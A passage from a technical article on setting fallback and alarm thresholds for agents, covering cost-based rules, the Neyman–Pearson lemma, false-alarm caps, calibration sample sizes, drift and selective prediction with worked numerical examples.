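In the running example, the weight on g is about 0.5, so the agent should fall back when r + 0.5g > 1. The delivery robot must tell a bin bag from a sleeping dog, and treating a dog as a bag incurs a loss of 100. If the chance of a dog is 0.6%, treating the object as a bag has an expected loss r of 0.6, so in a familiar state the robot should go ahead. A novelty score of 1 has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds 0.5, which isn't enough by itself to justify a halt. Together they come to 1.1, so the robot should ask.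 With separate thresholds for label doubt and novelty, the robot would go ahead.

The rule also corrects the confident answer that Chow's rule gave at a measurement of 10, far outside both known classes. If novel measurements are spread evenly between −50 and 50, the likelihood ratio at 10 is about 4 trillion, so the agent falls back under any sensible costs. A very rough guess about how novel measurements are distributed is enough for such an extreme input, but the guess matters much more for novel states that resemble familiar ones.

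### Tests with two scores

Real systems have neither the true expected loss nor the true likelihood ratio. Franc and colleagues therefore used a weighted sum of two existing scores, with an adjustable weight. One is the classifier's confidence, which predicts its errors well, and the other is a novelty score, such as the distance to the nearest training images.

One simulation compared confidence, the likelihood ratio and weighted sums of the two, using their true values. Three familiar classes overlapped, and the novel cases lay in the middle of one of them, where a classifier is often confident. Each method had to accept at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of novel ones. Confidence alone could not meet both conditions. The likelihood ratio alone met them with a 15.7% error rate on the familiar cases it accepted, and the best weighted sum reduced this to 13.3%.

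The gains on real images were much smaller. Franc and colleagues did not set costs for these tests, because the benchmark had an unrealistic share of novel images, more than half. They required the system to accept 80% of familiar images and limited the share of novel images it could accept. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the novel one, the errors per 100,000 accepted familiar images were 676 for confidence, 665 for distance and 652 for the two combined. The combination only matched the better of the two scores at detecting novel images. With handwritten digits as the familiar set and printed letters as the novel one, the combination made no errors on accepted digits, while confidence alone made about 14 per 100,000 and distance alone about 41. Franc and colleagues report that combining scores consistently beats using one, but on CIFAR-10, combining confidence with a different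 novelty score gave the same error rate as confidence alone.

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) later found large gains, but only with information about the novel cases. They estimated the likelihood ratio from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel images, which an operator might collect in deployment. The familiar images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and in one test the novel images came from closely related categories. On a summary measure of risk where lower is better, confidence alone scored 17.5, the estimated likelihood ratio alone 14.3, and their weighted sum 6.4. Standard novelty scores need no novel examples, but using them in place of the estimated ratio lost almost all of this gain, with the best such combinations scoring between 17.4 and 18.7. The paper also proves that, without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably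 learn the best rule from familiar examples alone.

Those results depend on the training mixture containing the kind of novelty that appears later. To test what happens when it doesn't, Narasimhan and colleagues trained one version of their method on a mixture with miscellaneous photographs as the novel part, then tested it on house numbers. Its average risk was 0.289, compared with 0.223 for a version trained only on familiar images. Both were lower than the 0.318 from using confidence alone.

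A poor novelty score can also make the combination worse than the better of its two scores alone. In ImageNet tests, Narasimhan and colleagues combined confidence with each of two novelty scores on eight novel sets. One combination did better than confidence alone on five sets and worse on three. The other did worse on all eight. The theorem guarantees the best result only for the true likelihood ratio, not for a score that a designer substitutes for it.

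Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, kept the confidence and novelty scores separate and gave each its own threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, using the novelty score alongside confidence lowered their measure of risk by at most about 3% when the novel images resembled the familiar ones, and by up to 15% when they looked very different. They also chose thresholds using one kind of novel image and tested them on another. The pair chosen this way scored 26.0 on a measure that is higher when correct answers are accepted and everything else is rejected, while the best pair chosen on the test images scored 31.9. The first pair still beat either single threshold, but the change in novel images removed much of the possible gain.

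### When π or M is wrong by a factor of ten

A designer who misjudges the base rate or the harm will put the threshold in the wrong place. Since M is much larger than c and π is small, the required likelihood ratio is close to c/(πM). Only the product of π and M matters, so overestimating either tenfold has nearly the same effect, and opposite errors cancel. In the running example, a tenfold error moves the threshold by about 1.15.

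| Designer's estimate of π or M | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Actual cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 2.50 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.35 |
| Correct | 1.35 | 8.9% | 74% | 0.22 |
| Ten times too high | 0.19 | 42% | 96% | 0.44 |

Overestimating and underestimating both lead to large losses, but the agent still does better than one that never halts. Overestimating does more harm here because false alarms in familiar states increase quickly as the threshold falls.

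The designer doesn't know which estimate is wrong, which weakens the case for erring on the low side. Underestimating a large harm is far worse than overestimating a small one. If the threshold stays at 1.35 and the harm from a miss is really 5,000, the agent loses 1.37 per decision, which is more than if it always halted and 0.77 more than with the right threshold. If the harm is only 50, the agent loses 0.10 per decision, 0.06 more than necessary.

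The expected cost of any threshold is linear in M, so a designer who is unsure of M should use its mean. If 50, 500 and 5,000 are equally likely, the mean is 1,850. The least-cost threshold then falls to 0.69, and the false-alarm rate rises from 8.9% to 24%. Using the median, 500, would lead to too few halts, because the largest value accounts for 90% of the expected harm.

An uncertain cost ratio also complicates the choice of detector, since the better detector may depend on how costly misses are. *Partial VOROS* (2025) averages each detector's cost over a range of ratios, treating them as equally likely. It counts only settings that keep the number of alarms within capacity and the share of genuine alarms above a minimum. In tests on two collections of hospital records, the researchers used this average to choose a model, then set a separate threshold for each cost ratio. The designer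 still has to supply the range, but a range is easier to defend than a single ratio.

Even with accurate costs, a formula that gives the least-cost threshold for true probabilities may do worse than a fixed threshold when the probabilities are unreliable. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that decide when to offer help without being asked. In one comparison, a threshold calculated from the costs of unwanted and missed offers found 39% of the moments when help was welcome, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 found 92%. The share of offers that were unwanted was also higher with the calculated threshold, at 40% compared with 28%, even though making fewer offers should have lowered it. *PRISM* links the result to uncalibrated probabilities.

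### Who can put a price on a harm nobody has seen

Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are hard to set, partly because an error on a familiar case and the harm from a novel one may come in different units. Narasimhan and colleagues leave them to the user's knowledge of the domain. For a novel state, that knowledge is thin by definition. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that familiar data are enough to set a detector's false-alarm rate, but trading false alarms against misses requires examples of novelty. (Engineers often cap the false-alarm rate for this reason.)

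The agent cannot work out M from its designed reward either, as the lava example showed, so a person has to supply M, or at least a range for it.

One way to estimate M is to start from the worst damage the agent could physically do. A delivery robot's weight and speed limit the damage it can cause, and an insurer can price an injury without knowing how it will happen. M is an average over all novel states, many of them harmless, so the cost of the worst case has to be multiplied by the share of novel states that lead to it. If an agent's records show that it has acted in 300 novel states without an accident, that share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the worst accident costs 50,000, M is at most about 500. This calculation assumes that future novel states resemble the 300 on record, which is hard to justify because novel states are by definition unfamiliar.

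Another approach is to work backwards from a threshold that somebody has already chosen. Solving the rule for M gives

M = c + c(1 − π) / (π × likelihood ratio at the threshold).

In the running example, a threshold of 3 is the least-cost choice only if a miss costs about 19 times as much as a halt. For a threshold of 2 the ratio is about 136, and for a threshold of 0 it is about 7,400. An engineer who cannot say what a broken bus shelter costs may still know that it costs more than 19 needless halts, and can then rule out a threshold of 3.

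The threshold also depends on whose losses count. The robot's owner bears the loss from every halt, while pedestrians and the city bear part of the harm from a miss. An owner who counts only the repair bill and the insurance premium will set a smaller M, and so a higher threshold, than pedestrians would choose.

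## Capping the false-alarm rate: the Neyman–Pearson criterion

A designer who cannot quantify the harm of a miss can instead limit how often the agent halts needlessly. The Neyman–Pearson criterion sets a maximum false-alarm rate α and chooses, from the detectors that stay within it, the one that detects novel states at the highest rate.

The criterion comes from the testing of scientific hypotheses. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson doubted that probability theory could show whether any particular hypothesis was true, so they looked for rules of behaviour that would not go wrong too often in the long run, such as a rule that rejects a true hypothesis at most once in a hundred times. For an agent, the hypothesis is that the state is familiar, and rejecting it means raising the alarm. Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors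 to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. Which error is worse depends on matters such as whether the punishment is death or a fine, and they left that judgement to the investigator.

### Why the best detector uses the likelihood ratio

A detector is defined by the set of observations that trigger its alarm. Adding an observation to the set raises the false-alarm rate by its probability in familiar states and the detection rate by its probability in novel ones. The likelihood ratio, the second probability divided by the first, therefore measures how much detection the designer gains per unit of false alarms. To maximize detection under the cap, the designer adds the observations with the highest ratios first and stops when the false-alarm rate reaches the cap. *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) explains this result as a balance of marginal benefit and marginal cost.

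For example, suppose a sensor gives only three readings:

| Reading | Probability in familiar states | Probability in novel states | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5% | 20% | 40 |
| Medium | 2.5% | 30% | 12 |
| Low | 97% | 50% | 0.5 |

With a 3% cap, the agent should raise the alarm on high and medium readings, which detects half of all novel states.

The proof compares this kind of detector, A, with any rival, B, whose false-alarm rate is no higher. A raises the alarm wherever the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off k, and it uses the whole budget. Observations that trigger both detectors make no difference to the comparison. Write P₀ for probability in familiar states and P₁ for probability in novel ones. Then

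P₁(only A alarms) ≥ k · P₀(only A alarms) ≥ k · P₀(only B alarms) ≥ P₁(only B alarms).

The first step holds because every observation that triggers A has a ratio above k. The second holds because B's false-alarm rate is no higher than A's, and the third because every observation that doesn't trigger A has a ratio of k or less. A therefore detects at least as many novel states as B, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

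When a score takes only a few values, there may be no threshold that meets the false-alarm cap exactly. With a 1% cap, for example, raising the alarm only on high readings might give a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while including all medium readings would bring it to 3%. The agent can raise the alarm only on high readings and detect 20% of novel states, or it can add a random one in five medium readings, which brings the false-alarm rate to 1% and detection to 26%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma needs this randomisation to cover every case. It rarely matters with a continuous score, because no single value has a noticeable probability. The least-cost rule never needs it, since acting and halting have the same expected cost at the boundary. A robot that randomly halts for one of two identical readings would be hard to defend after an accident, so it may be wiser to stay below the cap.

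The lemma assumes that the designer knows how observations are distributed in both kinds of state, but Neyman and Pearson showed that less knowledge is sometimes enough. In the running example, the likelihood ratio rises with the score whenever novel states have the higher mean, so a 1% cap gives a threshold of 2.33 whether that mean is 1, 2 or 5. If novel states might score unusually high or low, no single detector is best against both. Flagging both extremes is a reasonable compromise, but keeping the 1% cap then requires thresholds of ±2.58, which lowers the detection rate for the example's novel states from 37% to 28%.

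### The price implied by a cap

Like the Neyman–Pearson rule, the least-cost rule applies a cut-off to the likelihood ratio. The only difference is that the designer calculates the cut-off from the base rate and the costs, rather than choosing the value at which the false-alarm rate reaches its permitted limit.

| | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
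| Least-cost rule | 1.35 | 8.9% | 74% | 0.218 |
| 1% cap | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.324 |

Over a million decisions, the cap prevents about 78,900 false alarms but lets through 371 more novel states, each of which costs 499 more than a halt would have.

The likelihood ratio at a score of 2.33 is about 14. The least-cost rule would choose that cut-off if a halt cost about 7 instead of 1, with a miss still costing 500. A designer who sets a 1% cap in this environment is therefore acting as if a miss were about 71 times as bad as a halt, rather than 500 times. Every cap on a given detector implies some ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a halt.

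The implied price also changes with the base rate, even though the cap and threshold stay the same. The table again assumes a miss costs 500, and its last three columns use the true halt cost of 1.

| Base rate | Halt cost implied by a 1% cap | Least-cost false-alarm rate | Cost with a 1% cap | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63 | 42% | 3.15 | 0.61 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 0.324 | 0.218 |
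| 1 in 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.6% | 0.0414 | 0.0408 |

The 1% cap is almost ideal when one state in 10,000 is novel, but when one in 100 is novel, it leads to three times the loss of halting at every decision.

Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use this link to compute detectors. They attach a penalty to each cap, which turns the capped problem into an ordinary cost-weighted one, and then search for the penalties at which the caps hold. They divide each penalty by how common its class is to get a cost per case, so the same cap implies a different cost per case in an environment with different class frequencies.

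### Choosing between a cap and a price

Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, see a clear advantage in capping the false-alarm rate because it doesn't require the base rate, which training data often misrepresent. Engineers may have to break machines on purpose to collect examples of faults, and a cancer research hospital sees far more cancer than the general population does. For the choice between a cap and error costs, Scott and Nowak recommend using whichever the user can set more realistically.

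*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates the first point with the same two normal distributions as the running example. A 5% cap puts the threshold at 1.65 whatever the proportions of the two classes. A rule that minimises total errors puts it at 1 when the classes are equally common. If the higher-scoring class becomes twice as common as the other, that rule's threshold moves to 0.65 and its false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 26%. Whether that shift is a fault depends on why the proportions changed. If data collection distorted them, the cap protects against the distortion. If novel states really have become more common, the agent ought to halt more often, and a fixed cap prevents it.

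Caps are also easier to audit than least-cost thresholds. With a 1% cap, the agent in the running example raises about 10,400 alarms in a million decisions, and 9,990 of them are false. As long as novel states are rare, an inspector can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate by counting alarms, without working out which were genuine. To check a least-cost threshold, the inspector would first have to agree with the designer on the base rate and the harm of a miss.

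The cap may also reflect a real limit on how many alarms people can respond to, beyond which more alarms have no value. Scott and Nowak suggest setting α for a network intrusion detector so that the number of flagged events matches the staff available to examine them.

It is harder to justify a cap on the grounds that most alarms will be genuine. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits false alarms partly so that any warning probably indicates an unfamiliar situation. A cap doesn't ensure this when unfamiliar situations are rare. In the running example, only about one alarm in 28 is genuine under a 1% cap.

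The main argument for using costs is that they make the value judgement explicit. In the running example, capping false alarms at 1% is the same policy as valuing a broken bus shelter at 71 halts, but a company may find the cap easier to announce. People who would object to the valuation can't see it in the cap. A designer who prefers a cap can still calculate the valuation it implies over a plausible range of base rates. For base rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, a 1% cap implies that a miss is as bad as anywhere from 8 to about 700 halts.

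### Capping misses, or both errors

The same lemma also applies when the two errors are swapped. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes this design, which caps the rate of the more serious error and minimises the other. An agent could miss at most 1% of novel states and raise as few false alarms as possible. In the running example, this requires a threshold of −0.33, which gives a false-alarm rate of 63%. The average cost is then 0.63 per decision, compared with 0.5 for never halting. Such a cap makes sense only if a miss is about 14,000 times as bad as a halt.

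Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, cap the miss rate instead when forecasting state-led mass killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded the start of a killing, so a classifier that minimised total errors could do well by almost never predicting one. Their results with a random forest, their best method, suggest that forecasters who can tolerate false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases could aim to miss at most 20% of killings, with 90% confidence.

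Capping the miss rate requires past examples of the event the detector must not miss, and designers seldom have these for novel states. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without data on failures or assumptions about what unfamiliar situations look like. Designers therefore usually cap false alarms even when misses are the more serious error.

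Franc and colleagues propose a bounded TPR-FPR model that caps both error rates. Their terms are the reverse of those used here, because their "positive" is a familiar case that the system accepts. Their true positive rate (TPR) is therefore one minus the false-alarm rate, and their false positive rate (FPR) is the share of novel states in which the agent acts. The designer sets a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR, and the best rule that meets both limits is the one with the lowest average loss on the familiar cases it accepts.

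The solution has the same form as the cost-based rule for ambiguity and novelty. The agent falls back when

r + μg > λ,

where r is the expected loss from acting if the state is familiar and g is the likelihood ratio. The two limits determine μ and λ, so the designer needs neither the base rate nor the harm of a miss. When many inputs fall exactly on the boundary, the agent may have to choose among them at random, as with the medium readings above.

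It may be impossible to meet limits on both false alarms and misses. In the running example, a detector with a false-alarm rate of at most 10% misses at least 24% of novel states, so a designer who also wants to miss at most 20% needs a better detector. If the limit on misses is 30%, any threshold between 1.28 and 1.48 meets both limits. The designer can use this leeway to have the rule also refuse familiar cases in which the agent would probably make a mistake.

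Franc and colleagues also describe a version that requires a minimum share of accepted cases to be familiar, instead of limiting misses. This version requires the base rate and can be misleading when novelty is rare. If one state in a thousand is novel, an agent that never halts already meets a minimum of 99.9%.

### How many familiar examples a cap needs

A designer estimates the false-alarm rate from a sample of familiar states, called a calibration set. The obvious method, choosing the threshold that 1% of the sample exceeds, can result in a true false-alarm rate above 1%, because the sample may happen to contain unusually low scores. Tong and colleagues tested this method with a 5% cap. They simulated 1,000 data sets from the same two normal distributions as the running example, and the true false-alarm rate exceeded the cap in about half of them. Estimating the rate by cross-validation,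 which averages over several subsets of the data, didn't help.

Their remedy is to choose a higher threshold by an exact calculation. Sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if that score is too low, which means that at least k of the n scores fell below the correct threshold. Each score does so with probability 1 − α. If the scores are independent, then

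P(true false-alarm rate > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of n. The designer picks the smallest k that brings this probability below an acceptable level δ. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and it works with any detector that gives a score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, still use this procedure to set their thresholds.

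The safest choice within the sample is its highest score, k = n, for which the sum reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to at most δ gives the smallest usable sample:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

A designer needs 299 familiar examples to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is under 1%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) lists the requirements for other caps, including 59 examples for 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With only 150 examples, even setting the threshold at the highest score gives just 78% confidence that the rate is under 1%.

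A small sample also reduces detection. In the running example, the highest of 299 familiar scores is typically about 2.83. That threshold detects 20% of novel states, compared with 37% at the exact 1% threshold. With 3,000 examples, the designer can set the threshold at the 21st-highest score, typically about 2.46, and detect 32%. A designer who wants to cap false alarms should therefore collect far more examples than the minimum.

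Scott and Nowak prove a different guarantee for a detector chosen from a fixed family using examples of both classes. With high probability, its false-alarm rate is at most slightly above α, and its miss rate is at most slightly above the lowest the family can achieve. Both margins shrink as the samples grow. Tong and colleagues guarantee the cap α with no margin, but give no guarantee about the miss rate.

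Neither guarantee is certain to hold for a particular calibration set. Deng calibrated detectors of magnetic-tile defects to a 10% cap on false alarms, using 150 defect-free images each time, and measured their false-alarm rates on 786 others. Five of the six rates were between 4.8% and 9.2%, but the sixth was 12.3%, which is consistent with a guarantee that allows a small chance of failure.

Many robot monitors rely on a weaker guarantee from conformal prediction, which controls the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. If the threshold is the highest of n calibration scores, the average rate is 1/(n + 1), so 99 examples are enough for an average of 1%. But any one robot calibrated this way has a 37% chance of a false-alarm rate above 1%.

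The examples also have to be independent. A delivery robot can record 299 camera frames in a few seconds, but they all show the same street in the same light. Deng recommends calibrating on independent units, such as production batches instead of individual images. For a robot, that might mean using the highest novelty score from each of 299 separate trips. The cap would then apply to the share of trips with a false alarm.

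### When familiar conditions drift

A threshold's false-alarm rate may change after calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior undermine the false-alarm guarantee. In the running example, if wear raises every familiar score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 2.33 goes from 1% to 3.4%. Deng advises considering recalibration after any change to the camera, lighting, materials or process, and whenever monitoring shows that familiar scores have shifted.

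An alternative is to let the threshold adjust itself. One common method raises it after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every quiet step:

new threshold = old threshold + η(e − α),

where e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. As long as the threshold stays within a limited range, the rises and falls must cancel out in the long run, which happens only if the share of steps with an alarm is α. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, points out that this is true whatever causes the alarms. The method controls how often the monitor raises the alarm, so a rate that is exactly on target is no evidence that the monitor is still detecting anything.

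Atarmla's simulations used a target alarm rate of 10% and η = 0.05. When a fault permanently raised all scores by two standard deviations, the monitor produced exactly 40 extra alarms and then returned to its normal rate, with the threshold two standard deviations higher. If an agent moved permanently into a novel environment, the extra alarms would likewise stop after a while. Slow changes are even harder to detect. If scores rise by a thousandth of a standard deviation at each step, the alarm rate settles at 12%, however far the scores move.

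Slower adjustment helps with some faults, but Atarmla proves a limit for any monitor that has to tolerate harmless drift. Suppose scores may drift harmlessly up or down at speeds up to v. A fault that raises them at 2v while harmless drift lowers them at v produces the same scores as harmless upward drift at v, so the monitor cannot flag the fault more often than it would flag that drift. This is a worst case, and a monitor may do better if the fault and the opposing drift are unlikely to coincide.

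Information about how each run ended can separate some of these cases. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studied monitors that predict when a robot will fail at a task, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. Its monitor updated the threshold only after successful runs. In most simulated tests, this kept the false-alarm rate between 8.2% and 8.9%, while a fixed threshold gave rates between 8.2% and 23.2%. Under compound drift, when failures were frequent, the updating monitor's rate rose to between 19% and 37%. Updating after every run, including failures, made detection much worse. In one set of tests, that version flagged 29% of failing runs by the time they ended, compared with 94% for the version that updated only after successes.

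## Selective prediction: trading coverage against error

An agent that stays within a false-alarm cap may still be wrong in many of the cases where it acts. Selective prediction limits those errors directly. It describes a system by its coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, and its selective risk, the average loss on those cases. If every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the share of those cases the system gets wrong.

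Selective risk can be much higher than the share of all cases answered wrongly. With Chow's two overlapping labels and a 95% confidence threshold, the system answered 0.7% of all cases wrongly. But it answered only 32.5% of cases, so about 2% of its answers were wrong.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) shows how to limit an agent's errors either as a share of all the cases it receives or as a share of the cases it handles, which is its selective risk. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 cases a day and handles 100 of them. A 1% limit on errors among all cases received would let it get 10 of those 100 wrong, while a 1% limit on selective risk would allow only one error. Bai and Jin recommend the first limit when there is a fixed budget for total harm, and the second when the agent should accept only low-risk cases. The second is harder to guarantee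 because, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes, selective risk is a ratio whose denominator is random.

### Building the risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. To draw it, an engineer takes cases with known answers, sorts them from most to least confident, and counts the errors from the top down. Here are ten cases:

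| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 98% | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 97% | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 91% | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 88% | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 80% | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 71% | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 62% | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 55% | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

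Each row is a possible threshold. If the engineer wants a selective risk of at most 15%, the best choice is to answer at 80% confidence or above, which covers seven cases. Risk does not rise steadily as the threshold falls, so an engineer who worked down the list and stopped at the first row above 15% would have covered only three.

The area under the curve is the average of the last column, 15.3%. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk to expect if somebody picks the required coverage at random. If the same three errors were at the bottom of the list, the area would be 6.5%, and with a random order it would average 30%. On a scale from 0 for the ideal order to 1 for a random one, this ranking scores 0.38. The area is useful for comparing confidence scores, but an engineer whose system must handle 90% of cases should compare them at 90% coverage.

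### Three ways to set the trade-off

A designer can pose the problem in three ways. Chow's approach assigns a cost to each refusal and minimises the total cost. The second approach sets a maximum selective risk and maximises coverage, which helps when nobody can say what a refusal costs. The third sets a minimum coverage, perhaps because a limited number of people can take the refused cases, and minimises selective risk.

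Franc and colleagues proved in 2021 that all three lead to the same family of rules. The system should choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, accept it if that loss is below a threshold, and refuse if it is above. As with a false-alarm cap, the system may have to decide at random whether to accept answers exactly on the threshold.

To meet a minimum coverage, the system should accept the safest cases first and stop when it has enough. A cap on selective risk limits the average loss over accepted cases, so accepting cases with an expected loss below the cap leaves room for some above it. Taking the least risky cases above the cap first lets the system accept as many as possible. The threshold for a single case is therefore usually higher than the cap on the average.

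Chow's two normal distributions, with means two standard deviations apart, give these equivalent settings:

| Confidence required | Price of a refusal (error = 1) | Cap on selective risk | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 12.7% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 6.8% | 66.6% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.7% | 47.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 2.1% | 32.5% |

A designer who caps selective risk at 3.7% lets the agent act in some cases where it has a 10% chance of being wrong.

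The equivalence holds only for one set of conditions. Suppose the labels become harder to distinguish, so that the means are only one standard deviation apart, and the engineer recalculates each threshold in the 90% row. With fixed penalties, the threshold stays at 90% confidence and coverage falls to 4.8%. With a cap on the error rate, the threshold rises to 95% and the system answers only 0.7% of cases. With a minimum coverage, the threshold falls to 69% and 20% of the answers are wrong. An agent with a fixed coverage target therefore acts on weaker evidence when its task gets harder.

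All three rules depend only on how the cases are ranked. Franc and colleagues call a score a proper uncertainty score if it is always higher for a case with a higher expected loss.

They also give two ways to learn such a score for an existing classifier. One trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each case. The other minimises a substitute for the area under the curve. For each error, the substitute counts the cases ranked no safer than that error, including the error itself, and divides the total by the square of the number of cases. In the table above, the counts are 7, 3 and 1, which gives 11/100, or 0.11. The substitute never exceeds the area, and a smoothed version of it is easy to optimise. The area can exceed twice the substitute when the most confident answers are wrong, although Franc and colleagues state that it never does. If the only error among ten cases is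 the one ranked safest, the substitute is 0.10 and the area is 0.29.

### Guaranteeing an error rate from a finite sample

The curve comes from a sample, so a threshold that looks safe may owe something to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that allows for this. The designer supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a labelled sample that played no part in training, a target risk, and δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then works as follows:

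1. Sort the sample by confidence and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the n cases at or above that threshold and the k errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the range until it cannot be divided further.

The bound in step 3 is the error rate at which a sample with so few errors would be an unlikely piece of luck. It solves

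Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k.

Suppose the system made 10 errors in 1,000 accepted cases. If its true error rate were 1.7%, a sample this large would contain 10 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.7%. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, the same formula that gave the minimum sample for a false-alarm cap. At 95% confidence, 299 accepted cases without an error therefore support a bound of 1%.

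The 1.7% bound applies only to a threshold fixed in advance. Each threshold tried in a search is another chance to pass by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries. With 2,000 labelled cases it tries 11, and the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 accepted cases rises to about 2.1%. The same results would therefore meet a 2% target with a fixed threshold but not after a search. The search can also miss the threshold with the highest coverage, because errors do not always fall as confidence rises, but the bounds it calculates remain valid.

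Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on image classifiers, using half the labelled images to set thresholds and the other half to check them. They set δ at 0.001.

| Task | Error target | Coverage | Error on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.13% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

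The errors stayed below the published bounds in every test, but those bounds are tighter than the formula allows. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the system accepted about 3,911 images and made 31 errors. The published bound is 0.99%, but at 99.9% confidence the formula gives about 1.3% for a fixed threshold and 1.5% after accounting for the search over thresholds. The data support 0.99% with only about 88% confidence. Guaranteeing 1% error at 99.9% confidence would have required lower coverage.

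The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but with a poor score the model must reject more inputs to reach the same error rate. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, ranking images by the network's top probability gave a 10% error rate. Ranking them by how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off gave an error rate of more than 20%.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

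Conformal prediction, which answers only when its prediction set contains a single label, offers another route to a guarantee. With two labels, the method guarantees that the set omits the true label in a share ε of cases, but this is not the error rate among the answers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive that rate by noting that an empty set always omits the true label and a set with both labels never does. All other errors come from single-label sets, so

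error rate among answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

For example, suppose ε is 10% and 1,000 cases produce 20 empty sets, 600 single labels and 380 double ones. Of the 100 expected errors, 20 are empty sets and the other 80 are wrong single labels, so the estimated error rate among the 600 single labels is 13.3%. An engineer can make this estimate without knowing any true labels, as with Chow's method of counting refusals.

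Raising ε first turns double sets into answers and later turns answers into empty sets, so the refusal rate falls and then rises. Two values of ε can therefore give the same refusal rate, and the lower one gives fewer errors. Some refusal rates can't be achieved at any ε. In a test on 1,055 chemicals with a nearest-neighbour method, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues could not get the refusal rate below about 60%.

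The exact guarantee requires the system to learn the true label after every prediction, which is rarely practical. With a fixed calibration set of h examples, the engineer has to run the method at a stricter level,

ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h),

to be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that the overall error rate is at most ε. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 5% guarantee means running at about 1.1%. The formula for wrong answers should still use the 5%. The paper puts the stricter level there, which promises more than its theorem supports.

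Bai and Jin extend conformal guarantees to errors of unequal cost. To limit the average loss over all cases received, they scale losses so that the worst possible one is 1, and accept a new case if

(1 + total loss on calibration cases that looked at least as safe) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 in the numerator allows for the worst loss that the new case could cause, so limiting the average loss takes more calibration cases when the worst loss is larger. In the running example, the worst loss is 500, so keeping the average below 0.1 per decision requires α = 0.1/500 = 0.0002. The agent would need at least 4,999 calibration cases before it could act, even if none of the relevant ones had caused a loss. This guarantee also holds on average over possible calibration sets, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's is meant to hold for all but a share δ of them.

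### Scores derived from the Neyman–Pearson lemma

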